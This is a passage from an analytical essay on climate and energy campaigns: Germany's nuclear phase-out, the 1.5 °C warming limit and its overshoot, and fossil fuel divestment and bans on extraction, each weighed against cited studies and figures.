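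In *Critical response to the scientific article*, Wietschel, Breitschopf and three colleagues at the Fraunhofer institutes, a German network for applied research, reject the calculation. They argue that Emblemsvåg counted most of the spending on renewables twice, because owners of wind and solar plants used the subsidies to pay for the plants. They give the example of a student who pays €300 a month for a car, €200 of which comes from his parents. Emblemsvåg's method would put the cost of the car at €500 a month. They also object that he ignored state support for nuclear power, and think his figure for wind investment in 2002 is about four times too high.

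Wietschel and colleagues report his estimated savings as about €600 billion for keeping the old reactors and €332 billion for building new ones as well. Removing the €309 billion in double-counted subsidies reduces the first saving to about €290 billion and the second to about €23 billion. This calculation keeps his other assumptions, including his decision to leave out financing costs, which are unusually high for nuclear plants.

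He also assumes that Germany could have built the reactors in time. In 2005, Finland began building a reactor of the European design he considers, and it did not start regular production until 2023. His other example, a South Korean design, has taken less time to build, but nobody has built one in Europe. The economic research institute DIW Berlin estimated in 2019 that a private investor in a new nuclear plant would lose €5 billion on average. That is a good reason not to build reactors, but it has little bearing on whether to close reactors that are already paid for.

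### The case for the phase-out

Defenders of the phase-out point to renewables, which grew from about 6 percent of German electricity consumption in 2000 to more than half in 2023. Coal generation also fell over the whole period. Both facts are compatible with the findings of Jarvis and colleagues, since coal use would have fallen sooner if the reactors had kept running.

Their stronger argument is political. Emblemsvåg himself traces the Energiewende, Germany's shift to renewable energy, to the anti-nuclear movement of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Activists needed an answer to the claim that the country would run short of electricity without nuclear power, and many promoted wind and solar long before these were cheap. The government that negotiated the nuclear exit also passed the Renewable Energy Sources Act in 2000, which guaranteed payments to anyone who supplied renewable electricity.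 German demand helped manufacturers cut the price of solar panels, which benefited other countries too.

This is good evidence that the movement helped renewables, but weaker evidence that renewables required the closures, because the 2010 law combined longer reactor operation with payments from the utilities into a renewable energy fund. Britain kept its nuclear plants, built large offshore wind farms and closed its last coal plant in 2024. German politics might not have allowed the same combination. Renewable energy companies feared that reactors would compete with them for grid space, and a long fight over extensions could have discouraged investment. Nobody can test this because the 2010 law lasted only a few months.

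The phase-out also limited the amount of nuclear waste, for which Germany still has no permanent storage site. It may have made a site easier to find, because opponents no longer had to fear that building one would help the industry expand. But most of the waste existed before 2011, so Germany would have needed a site anyway.

### A success that harmed another goal

Many supporters of the phase-out also wanted less air pollution and, later, lower carbon emissions. On the best available estimate, the law the movement had demanded and won made both worse for at least eight years. Few people in 1975 treated climate change as a political issue, so the occupiers of Wyhl are unlikely to have considered it. By 2011 the Greens had made it one of their main issues, but they still supported closing reactors before coal plants.

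Public perceptions of risk help explain this. A 2015 survey found that 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, especially for people who remember Chernobyl, while particular deaths are hard to attribute to a coal plant. Support was much weaker during the energy crisis that followed the invasion of Ukraine. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 percent thought the final closures were wrong.

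A person could accept the estimates of the added deaths and still support the ban, either because they considered even a small chance of a catastrophe unacceptable or because they objected to leaving waste for later generations. But the movement had no obvious way to reconsider its demand as circumstances changed. Many people had joined the Greens to close the reactors, and a party leader who proposed keeping some reactors open would have risked splitting the party.

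### The chancellor's verdict and the prospects of a restart

Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026 and said Germany did not have enough generating capacity, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*. He has a political interest in blaming earlier governments for high electricity prices, though his own party led the government that passed the 2011 law. In April he said the decision was nevertheless not open to revision, according to Lenta.ru's *Мерц отказался верить в спасение Германии при помощи мирного атома* (2026), a Russian report that relies on the state news agency TASS.

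In June a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They argued that Germany still had the sites, equipment and skilled staff for the last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2. But the owners have begun to dismantle these plants, and the plants' licences to generate electricity have expired. Parliament would have to change the law to allow a restart, but Merz governs with the Social Democrats, who oppose a return to nuclear power.

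The three reactors produced about 32 billion kilowatt-hours a year before they closed, according to Vesti.az's *Немецкие атомщики призвали Мерца вернуть в строй закрытые АЭС*, which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild. Restarting all of them would restore about a quarter of Germany's 2010 nuclear output.

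## The 1.5 °C warming limit

Germany's parliament could close the country's reactors on its own authority, but limiting global warming depends on nearly every government. The demand to keep warming below 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels came from the governments of small island states, which emit very little themselves and pursued the limit through conventional diplomacy. Meeting any temperature limit requires a halt to net emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2), because the planet keeps warming until they fall to about zero. The limit therefore determines roughly when emissions must reach that point, with a lower limit requiring an earlier date.

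### From Copenhagen to Paris

The European Union had backed a limit of 2 °C since 1996, and by 2009 the other large economies had broadly accepted it. The Alliance of Small Island States feared that 2 °C would destroy most coral reefs and make some low-lying islands uninhabitable. At the Copenhagen climate summit that December, its members campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", and more than 100 countries supported them. The writer Mark Lynas, who advised the Maldives, said afterwards in The Guardian that a Chinese delegate had tried to remove the 1.5 °C target, and that it remained only in very weak wording.

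The Copenhagen Accord endorsed a 2 °C limit and promised to consider 1.5 °C in a review by 2015. This small concession proved useful because negotiators questioned more than 70 scientists during the review, and their evidence undermined the idea that 2 °C was safe. The review's report called the science on 1.5 °C less robust but advised governments to aim as low as possible.

Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, led a "High Ambition Coalition" at the 2015 Paris summit. The European Union, the United States and eventually Brazil joined it. The Paris Agreement commits countries to holding warming "well below 2 °C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C.

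Large emitters could accept the 1.5 °C goal because it required little of them at the time. The goal was collective, each country chose its own emissions pledge, and there was no penalty for missing it. In the decision adopting the agreement, governments noted that existing pledges were too weak even for 2 °C. The United States also obtained a clause stating that the agreement's provision on climate damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. Many observers saw this clause as one of the concessions made in return for including 1.5 °C. Like Reagan's zero option, the 1.5 °C goal became official policy with the support of governments that did not expect to achieve it.

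### How the aspiration gained force

In Paris, governments asked the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to report on 1.5 °C by 2018. Until then, researchers had studied 2 °C much more closely. The IPCC found that coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5 °C and by more than 99 percent at 2 °C. In computer-modelled pathways that kept warming to 1.5 °C, or passed it only slightly before returning below it, CO2 emissions fell by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

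This gave campaigners a date, 2050, that a government or company could adopt. In mid-2019 countries with net-zero targets produced about 16 percent of the world's economic output, according to the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank. By the Glasgow summit of November 2021 the share was about 90 percent. Britain had put the date into law, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea had also adopted it. China chose 2060 and India 2070.

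Courts then began to give the limit legal weight. In 2021 a Dutch court relied on 1.5 °C pathways when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. Also in 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a group of older Swiss women, partly because Switzerland had not worked out how much it could still emit.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on countries' climate obligations. Pacific law students had started the campaign for the opinion, and the island state of Vanuatu took it to the UN. The judges described 1.5 °C as the "primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement and said that countries' pledges must be capable of contributing adequately to it. They relied partly on decisions at later summits, where governments had repeatedly endorsed the 1.5 °C limit. The opinion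 is not binding, but governments that had treated these endorsements as inconsequential had helped turn an aspiration into a legal standard.

### What followed from 1.5 °C and not from 2 °C

Much of this could have happened with a 2 °C limit, though more slowly. The table compares the two limits, using the IPCC's 2018 report and the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) 2026 figures, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints.

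| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **IPCC, 2018** | | |
| Cut in CO2 by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 25% |
| Net-zero CO2 | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |
| **UNEP, 2026** | | |
| Cut in all greenhouse gases by 2035, from 2025 | 45% | 24% |
| Cut by 2040, from 2025 | 69% | 37% |
| Peak warming, with a 66% chance of staying within it | 1.7–1.8 °C | 1.9 °C |

Any limit on warming eventually requires net zero emissions, but the 2050 date depended on the 1.5 °C limit. With only a 2 °C limit, campaigners would have had a much weaker scientific case for asking rich countries to reach net zero before about 2070, although they could still have argued that rich countries should go first.

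Litigation did not depend on the 1.5 °C limit either. In the Urgenda case, Dutch courts ordered their government to cut emissions by 25 percent by 2020, a figure based on research on 2 °C. The first ruling came six months before the Paris summit. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court used a carbon budget for 1.75 °C when it required the government to plan further ahead. The International Court's opinion is the clearest case of a legal result that followed from the 1.5 °C limit.

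The effect on emissions is much harder to find. CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before, according to Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. But solar and wind power became cheap partly because of subsidies that predate the Paris Agreement. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, so governments are not doing enough to meet even the older goal. If they also kept their pledges and net-zero promises, warming would reach about 2.1 °C. The lower limit has therefore probably changed what governments promise more than what they do, and its effect on emissions depends largely on promises due decades from now.

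### How many years are left

A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project put the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes and that year's emissions, including those from deforestation, at 43.3 billion tonnes.

150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years

At the 2026 rate, the budget would run out around the middle of 2030. Such budgets normally give only an even chance of staying below the limit, and the estimates change as scientists learn more. In 2021 the IPCC estimated the budget at 500 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2020. Countries have emitted nearly 300 billion tonnes since that date, which would leave about 200 billion if nothing else had changed.

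A rough check using temperature gives a similar answer. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球增溫控在1.5度內 碳預算估不到4年耗盡* (2026), which leaves 0.13 °C before the limit. UNEP estimates that five years of CO2 emissions at current levels add about 0.1 °C, so warming would reach 1.5 °C in six or seven years, in about 2031 or 2032. The carbon budget gives an earlier date partly because it also allows for future warming from methane and other gases.

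### Temperatures and pledges in late 2026

The Paris limit refers to an average over decades, so one hot year does not breach it. The *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) by WMO, the UN's weather agency, puts the first nine months of 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the pre-industrial average. The South Korean site iNews24 gives the agency's earlier figures as 1.46 °C in 2023, 1.55 °C in 2024 and 1.43 °C in 2025, an average of 1.48 °C.

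A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that temporarily raises temperatures worldwide, made the last months of 2026 hotter. Warming reached 1.75 °C in October, and Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, put the chance that the whole year would exceed 1.5 °C at more than 99 percent, as 潘 reported in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (2026). In May the UN weather agency gave a 75 percent chance that average warming for 2026 to 2030 would exceed 1.5 °C, according to the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre.

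Existing pledges would not bring temperatures back down. UNEP's lowest remaining pathway to 1.5 °C requires emissions to fall by 18 percent between 2025 and 2030 and by 45 percent by 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares this with current pledges, which would cut emissions by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035, even if every country met them. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and UNEP no longer counts its pledge.

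### How overshoot entered official language

Scientists modelled overshoot well before diplomats accepted it. Of the 90 pathways to 1.5 °C in the IPCC's 2018 report, only nine stayed below the limit throughout. In the others, warming passed the limit and later fell as CO2 was removed from the air.

In November 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a temporary overshoot of 1.5 °C was "now inevitable", according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. Later that month, governments at the COP30 summit in Brazil resolved in UNFCCC's *Global Mutirão* (2025) to limit "the magnitude and the duration of any temperature overshoot". Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) reports that nobody objected to the text's adoption. The trade publication OGN News called it the first COP text to acknowledge a likely overshoot, though the phrase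 "any temperature overshoot" left open whether one would happen. Governments also promised in the text to keep 1.5 °C "within reach". Some observers had feared that governments would use the text to retreat from the limit, according to RELX's *COP30’s Global ‘Collective Effort’*, but it reaffirmed both temperature goals.

UNEP published its first report on exceeding the limit in September 2026. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* notes that UNEP now called staying below 1.5 °C impossible, having previously called it unlikely. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above".

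The draft agreement for the COP31 summit in Turkey that November went further than the text from Brazil. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5 °C and proposed a high-level discussion of overshoot. The draft never took effect, as the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Marshall Islands, which had led the coalition in Paris, was among the objectors. The summit therefore produced no joint statement reaffirming the need to limit warming to 1.5 °C, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

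### The dispute over credibility

The German political scientist Oliver Geden warned about this kind of target before Paris, in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015). He argued that scientific advisers had kept the 2 °C limit looking achievable by assuming that someone would remove huge amounts of CO2 later. Politicians could therefore postpone cuts without admitting that they were missing the target.

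His criticism applies at least as well to the 1.5 °C limit. UNEP's pathway back to the limit requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 this century, or more than 4 billion tonnes a year if spread evenly over the remaining years. New forests absorb roughly 2 billion tonnes a year, about half of what permanent deforestation releases. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, remove about 2 million tonnes a year, less than fossil fuels emit in half an hour.

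UNEP also changed the pathway against which it measures countries' pledges. Under the most ambitious pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new pathway to 1.5 °C, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one. The gap is smaller because the new pathway allows a higher peak, not because countries promised more. UNEP explains the change openly, but it still shows how redefining a missed target can keep it in use.

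In the pathways to 1.5 °C in the IPCC's 2018 report, emissions fell steeply by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into a 12-year deadline for preventing a catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama et al., 2019) argues that climate damage increases gradually, but a deadline suggests that the world is safe before a date and lost after it. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, some people may decide that the warnings were false, while others may decide that it is too late to act. Myles Allen, one of the IPCC report's lead authors, also cautioned protesters against the 12-year slogan.

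Defenders reply that the limit remains useful after the world passes it. According to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), Guterres said that "overshoot is not surrender" and Andersen said that every additional fraction of a degree increases the damage. The limit also lets governments, courts and voters rank policies by how far and for how long they would push temperatures above it.

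This is a good reason to keep cutting emissions, but it would apply equally to a limit of 1.6 °C or 1.8 °C. The better argument for keeping the limit at 1.5 °C is that national targets, the International Court's opinion and much else now depend on it. If governments raised the limit, they would weaken the islands' legal case and could expect demands to raise it again. But returning to 1.5 °C would not undo all the damage. UNEP warned in its report on overshoot that for small islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*.

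People who support the limit also disagree about which message causes fatalism. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, accepts that overshoot is inevitable. In the group's *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he complained that UNEP had described the problem well but said too little about phasing out fossil fuels, and that this omission could discourage people from acting. Asayama and colleagues would say the risk starts earlier, with the deadline itself.

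### How people react to a missed target

The survey evidence on whether failure leads to distrust is mostly indirect. In 2021 Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 percent agreed that humanity was doomed. Those who thought their government was responding badly to climate change tended to be more distressed. This fits the claim, but the survey did not ask about 1.5 °C, and anxious people may simply judge governments more harshly.

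Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested climate messages on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening information made people about 12 percentage points more willing to share a message about climate change. None of the messages made people work harder at a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several reduced their effort. Frightening people may therefore lead them to spread a warning without leading them to do much about it, although the participants read about the effects of climate change and not about a broken promise.

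Scientists who had given up on the limit offer a more direct comparison. In 2024 The Guardian surveyed 380 senior IPCC authors and found that only 6 percent expected the world to stay within 1.5 °C. Many described despair or anger, but many also said they would continue their work. The public might react differently, because these scientists know the subject unusually well and are professionally committed to it.

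The governments that campaigned for 1.5 °C have not abandoned the cause so far. At the summit in Turkey, Carbon Brief found growing coalitions of countries promoting plans to move away from fossil fuels, even though the main agreement had failed. The limit's gradual failure may have helped. Because the limit refers to an average over decades, the UN took almost a year to move from "inevitable" to "impossible", and opponents had no single day on which they could declare that it had been exceeded. A campaign that names a year gives its opponents such a date.

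## Fossil fuel divestment and the demand to keep fossil fuels in the ground

Climate campaigners have also used the carbon budget to campaign against the companies that extract coal, oil and gas. They want universities, churches, pension funds and other institutions to divest from these companies by selling their shares and bonds. They also want governments to stop approving new mines, wells and pipelines. With these two demands, campaigners single out an industry and call for its main business to end, whereas a temperature limit lets each government choose how to cut emissions.

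### Bill McKibben's three numbers

The writer Bill McKibben, who founded the climate group 350.org, popularised the argument in Rolling Stone magazine in July 2012. Center for Global Development's *Terrifying New Math and Old Politics* (2012) lists his three numbers:

- 2 °C, the warming limit that governments had accepted in Copenhagen
- 565 billion tonnes, the CO2 that people could still emit by 2050 with a reasonable chance of staying below 2 °C
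- 2,795 billion tonnes, the CO2 that would come from burning the coal, oil and gas in proven reserves.

Dividing the second number by the third gives about 0.2, so roughly four-fifths of the reserves would have to stay in the ground. The figures came from Carbon Tracker, a group of British financial analysts. They warned investors that much of this fuel could become a "stranded asset", meaning property that loses value early because its owner can't use or sell it. McKibben turned their warning about financial risk into an accusation against the industry. His model was the 1980s campaign against companies doing business in apartheid South Africa.

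In 2012, 350.org asked institutions to stop buying fossil fuel shares immediately and to sell those they already owned within five years. The US government was not considering anything similar, and President Barack Obama ran for re-election that year on an "all of the above" energy policy that included more oil and gas. Divestment was also limited because state-owned companies hold most of the world's oil. Universities could not divest from Saudi Aramco, for example, because it had not yet offered shares to the public.

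The campaign grew quickly by its own count. Stand.earth, a campaign group, has put the assets of divesting institutions at $39.2 trillion, but this is the total wealth the institutions manage, and they sold only a small part of it. An earlier count credited Norway, for example, with $1.2 trillion in pledges, mainly because its central bank had recommended that the sovereign wealth fund sell its oil and gas shares. In 2019 the government told the fund to sell only its shares in companies that specialised in exploration and production, which were worth less than $10 billion.

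### The effect of selling shares

When an institution sells a share, another investor buys it, and the company's bank balance doesn't change. The sale can still hurt the company if the share price has to fall to attract a buyer. A lower share price means investors expect a higher return on each dollar they put in. This return is the company's cost of capital, and when it rises, fewer new projects are worth building.

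Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated the size of this effect. In their model, some investors refuse to hold "dirty" stocks, and the rest must hold more of them than they otherwise would. The remaining investors want compensation for the added risk. The change in the cost of capital is approximately:

market risk premium × dirty share of the market × (share of investors who sell ÷ share who do not) × (1 − correlation²)

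The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from stocks compared with safe assets. The correlation measures how closely dirty and clean stocks move together. If it is very high, holding more dirty stocks adds little risk, so a very small discount is enough to attract investors.

Berk and van Binsbergen used a risk premium of 6 percent. They classed large US companies as dirty if they were not in FTSE4Good, an ethical index. These companies made up 27 percent of the market and had a correlation of 0.93 with the others. Funds with environmental, social and governance (ESG) aims held 2 percent of mutual fund assets.

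0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000045

They report the result as 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that needed an 8 percent return on a new project would now need about 8.004 percent.

| Assumptions | Investors who sell | Dirty share of market | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
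| Only stocks that no socially conscious fund holds | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| Highest industry estimate of ESG investors | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |

The cost of capital would rise by a full percentage point only if more than 80 percent of investors sold. The result does not depend much on the broad definition of a dirty company. If fossil fuel companies made up 5 percent of the market and had a correlation of 0.6 with the rest, the formula would give about 0.4 basis points.

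The share of investors who divest matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2025) puts ESG funds at 25 percent of managed financial assets in 2024, which would give about 7 basis points. But many ESG funds still own shares in oil companies, so the share that has divested is smaller.

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their model against share prices from 2002 to 2021. When a company joined the ethical index, its price rose by about 0.24 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

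### The effect on loans and bonds

The calculation covers shares that investors trade with each other, but between 2000 and 2015 oil and gas companies raised only about 10 percent of their new money by issuing shares. About 64 percent came from bank loans and 26 percent from bonds. A bank that refuses a loan withholds new money, although another bank may make the loan instead.

In *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?*, Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues (2021) studied 33 countries and found that oil and gas companies raised less money in countries where institutions had pledged to divest more. In a 2019 draft, Cojoianu and colleagues estimated from 19,057 loans, bond issues and share issues that a 1 percent increase in the assets of pledging institutions was associated with a 0.11 percent fall in fundraising the following year. For Britain in 2015, another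 $1 billion in pledges was associated with about $350 million less fundraising, in an industry that raised an average of $16.5 billion a year.

This effect is much larger than Berk and van Binsbergen's, but divestment may not have caused it. In the draft, pledges by churches, charities, governments and other non-financial bodies predicted lower fundraising, while pledges by banks, insurers and pension funds did not. If withdrawing money were the cause, pledges by financial institutions should have mattered most. Public hostility to fossil fuels could have produced both the pledges and the caution among lenders. Pledges also multiplied just before the oil price collapsed in 2014, and the researchers could control for a worldwide fall in lending more easily than for one that hit some countries harder.

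The money may also have moved abroad. In the published version, banks in countries with many pledges and strict environmental policies lent more to foreign oil and gas companies. The draft reported no such link, so the result seems to depend on the method. Francisco Ascui, one of the researchers, said in the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Research Shows Fossil Fuel Divestment Works* (2021) that global oil and gas finance had still grown by more than 8 percent a year since 2008.

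### Stigma and the law

Many campaigners wanted to make fossil fuel companies disreputable, as supporters of the 2017 treaty hoped to do with nuclear weapons, and never expected to cut off the companies' funding. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, a University of Oxford study, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) compared the new movement with earlier divestment campaigns over tobacco, apartheid, armaments, gambling and pornography. They concluded that divestment itself had little effect on share prices or fundraising, but that stigma could do serious damage. Caldecott said that campaigners in every case they reviewed had successfully lobbied for restrictive laws, according to AlterNet's *Divestment campaign against fossil fuels could cause significant damage* (2013).

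At that point 41 institutions had joined the fossil fuel campaign, including 17 cities, 11 religious bodies and 6 colleges and universities. The Oxford researchers thought the campaign was moving faster than earlier ones.

The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because it is drawn from well-known campaigns, which are more likely to have succeeded. Those campaigns also had other forces behind them. Tobacco laws followed decades of medical research. Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986 during an uprising there, and divestment was only one part of a large movement against apartheid. The fossil fuel campaign has since prompted some laws against divestment. In 2021, Texas restricted state business with financial companies that boycott the oil and gas industry.

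Fossil fuel companies have treated divestment as a possible threat. By 2019 Shell had warned in an annual report that divestment could have a "material adverse effect" on its share price and access to capital, according to S&P Global. ECGI's *Divestment more than just selling shares* asks why industry and politicians would resist divestment so strongly if it didn't matter. But companies list many remote risks in annual reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, and politicians can win votes by opposing a campaign that has no economic effect.

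Researchers found that divestment announcements shared widely on social media lowered oil companies' share prices, according to Gas Outlook's *Viral divestment pledges tank gas, oil major shares*. This fits the idea that an announcement works as a public statement, since the number of shares an investor sells doesn't depend on how many people read about the sale. However, a brief fall in share price doesn't mean that a project will be cancelled.

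### Whether selling gives up influence

Berk and van Binsbergen argue that investors who care about the climate should buy shares in polluting companies and vote, because selling shares gives the votes to someone who probably cares less. In van Binsbergen's example, a green proposal has 49 percent support at a shareholders' meeting, and an investor with a little over 1 percent could decide the outcome. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the small investment fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with the support of three very large fund managers.

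Campaigners reply that engagement with oil companies has failed. According to Common Dreams, the Church of England said it divested in 2023 because the companies had not changed after it urged them to adopt policies in line with the Paris Agreement. ExxonMobil's later conduct supports the campaigners' view. After the new directors joined, it bought the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, and in 2024 it sued two investors who had proposed faster emissions cuts. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) adds that responsible funds may lack the incentive, staff and expertise to change a company.

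Shareholder votes are most useful when a company can change without giving up its main business. A shareholder can press an oil company to repair methane leaks, which may save money. To pass a proposal to stop producing oil, other shareholders would have to vote against their own returns. Engagement is therefore better suited to partial measures than to the campaign's full demand. An investor can combine engagement with divestment by threatening to sell if talks fail.

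### McKibben's effect on the American debate

In The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment*, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman thought McKibben had changed the climate debate through a positive radical flank effect, even though by 2017 the campaign looked like a failure by its own financial measures. They acknowledged that few institutions had divested and that the shares of large fossil fuel companies had barely reacted.

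Schifeling and Hoffman examined about 42,000 articles published in 300 newspapers from 2011 to 2015. They used text analysis to map the main people, organisations and issues and track how the map changed, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. They found that marginal ideas became more prominent as newspapers covered McKibben. These included stranded assets and other arguments about financial risk, which sounded milder than a call to shun an entire industry.

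Divestment was mainly a radical demand that campaigners pursued through petitions and meetings with trustees, so the study comes closer to isolating the effect of a demand than studies of groups that block roads. It doesn't isolate that effect completely, because McKibben was also leading protests against an oil pipeline during those years.

The evidence that McKibben caused the change is less convincing. Carbon Tracker had published its analysis before he used it, so the milder argument came first and he helped to spread it. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned insurers about stranded assets, which would have drawn attention to the idea without any campaign. Hoffman also said in 3BL Media's *A Seemingly Symbolic Activist Action Actually Shifted the Climate Change Debate* that few journalists had been writing about stranded assets or cap-and-trade, a system of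 tradable pollution permits. This can't be right for cap-and-trade, because the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009 and newspapers covered it at length.

Newspaper articles also cannot show an effect on policy. Journalists may discuss a carbon price more often while legislators remain just as unwilling to vote for one. Congress has not enacted a national carbon tax or a cap-and-trade system for CO2 since the campaign began.

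### Keystone XL and bans on exploration

The campaign against extraction began with Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Canada towards refineries on the US Gulf coast. Because the pipeline would cross the border, it needed the president's approval, so campaigners could direct all their pressure at one person. In August and September 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House. *Strategic Gestures in Bill McKibben's Climate Change Rhetoric* treats such campaigns as symbolic acts that can also have material consequences.

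Obama rejected the Keystone XL pipeline in November 2015, shortly before the Paris summit. Trump approved it in 2017, and President Joe Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office in 2021. The developer abandoned the project that June. Landowners, Indigenous groups and courts in Nebraska and Montana had delayed it for years, and the fall in oil prices had weakened the case for it. The campaign was still probably decisive, because without it neither Obama nor Biden would have had much reason to refuse the pipeline.

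Several governments then restricted exploration nationwide. France stopped issuing new exploration permits in 2017 and set 2040 as the end of production. New Zealand ended new offshore permits in 2018. Denmark, then the European Union's largest oil producer, cancelled future licensing rounds in 2020 and will stop production by 2050. Ireland and Spain passed bans in 2021, and Britain's Labour government later adopted a similar policy.

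Most of these countries gave up little. France's own wells supplied only about 1 percent of the oil it used. In Denmark, the French company Total had withdrawn from the licensing round before the government cancelled it. None of the world's largest producers has adopted such a ban.

### Whether other countries would produce the oil instead

When a country stops drilling for oil, other producers replace only part of the lost supply, although critics argue that production just moves elsewhere. The world price rises slightly, so other producers pump more, but consumers also use less.

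How much of the withheld oil other producers replace depends on how strongly producers and consumers respond to price. Suppose a 1 percent rise in price makes other producers supply 0.6 percent more and consumers use 0.4 percent less. Other producers then replace 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 60 percent, of each barrel withheld, and world consumption falls by 0.4 barrels. Erickson and Lazarus (2014) estimated in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* that each additional barrel produced because of Keystone XL would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels.

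This estimate assumes that blocking the pipeline keeps the oil in the ground. The US State Department doubted that in 2014, because companies could move the oil by train or through other pipelines. Canada's oil output has grown by more than half since 2011, so the victory over Keystone XL did not stop the industry's expansion, though it may have made it slower and more expensive.

When a country limits its fossil fuel production, other producers replace some of the lost supply. Emissions therefore fall by less than the withheld fuel would have produced, but a country that acts alone still loses all the revenue from that fuel. This gives producers a reason to act together, since the more of them that join, the less the others can replace.

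### The treaty proposal and the climate summits

Campaigners have proposed a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, named after the 1968 nuclear agreement. It would stop new extraction, phase out existing production and help workers and poorer countries adjust. Vanuatu called for such a treaty at the United Nations in 2022. By November 2026 more than 25 countries were developing the proposal, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, which hopes they will agree to open formal negotiations. The initiative says the International Court of Justice has made clear that countries have a legal duty to limit production. The court said, more cautiously, that a government may be acting unlawfully if it fails to protect the climate, including by producing or licensing fossil fuels.

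At UN climate summits, any determined group of countries can block an agreement. More than 100 governments wanted the 2023 summit in Dubai to endorse a phase-out of fossil fuels. The final text instead called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", with no date for ending production. It was still the first summit decision to call for a move away from all fossil fuels, after nearly thirty years of meetings.

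The 2025 summit in Brazil did not repeat the phrase. McDonnell (2025) reports in *COP30 falls short of ambitious deal* that the decision left out a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, and that observers blamed the Gulf states, Russia and India. Brazil promised to write a roadmap independently, and supporters arranged their own conference.

Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a conference on phasing down fossil fuels in the coal port of Santa Marta in April 2026. Between 56 and 59 countries attended, depending on the count. Producers including Canada, Norway, Brazil and Angola came, while the United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia stayed away. The participants made no binding commitments. According to Down To Earth's *Countries representing one-third of global GDP move to operationalise fossil fuel phase-down* (2026), they agreed to work on national roadmaps, finance,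 and coordination between producers and consumers. They also launched a scientific panel and planned a second conference, which Tuvalu and Ireland will host in 2027. Common Dreams' *'Only the Beginning'* reports that France presented a plan to remove coal from its electricity grid by 2027 and phase out oil by 2045 and gas by 2050.

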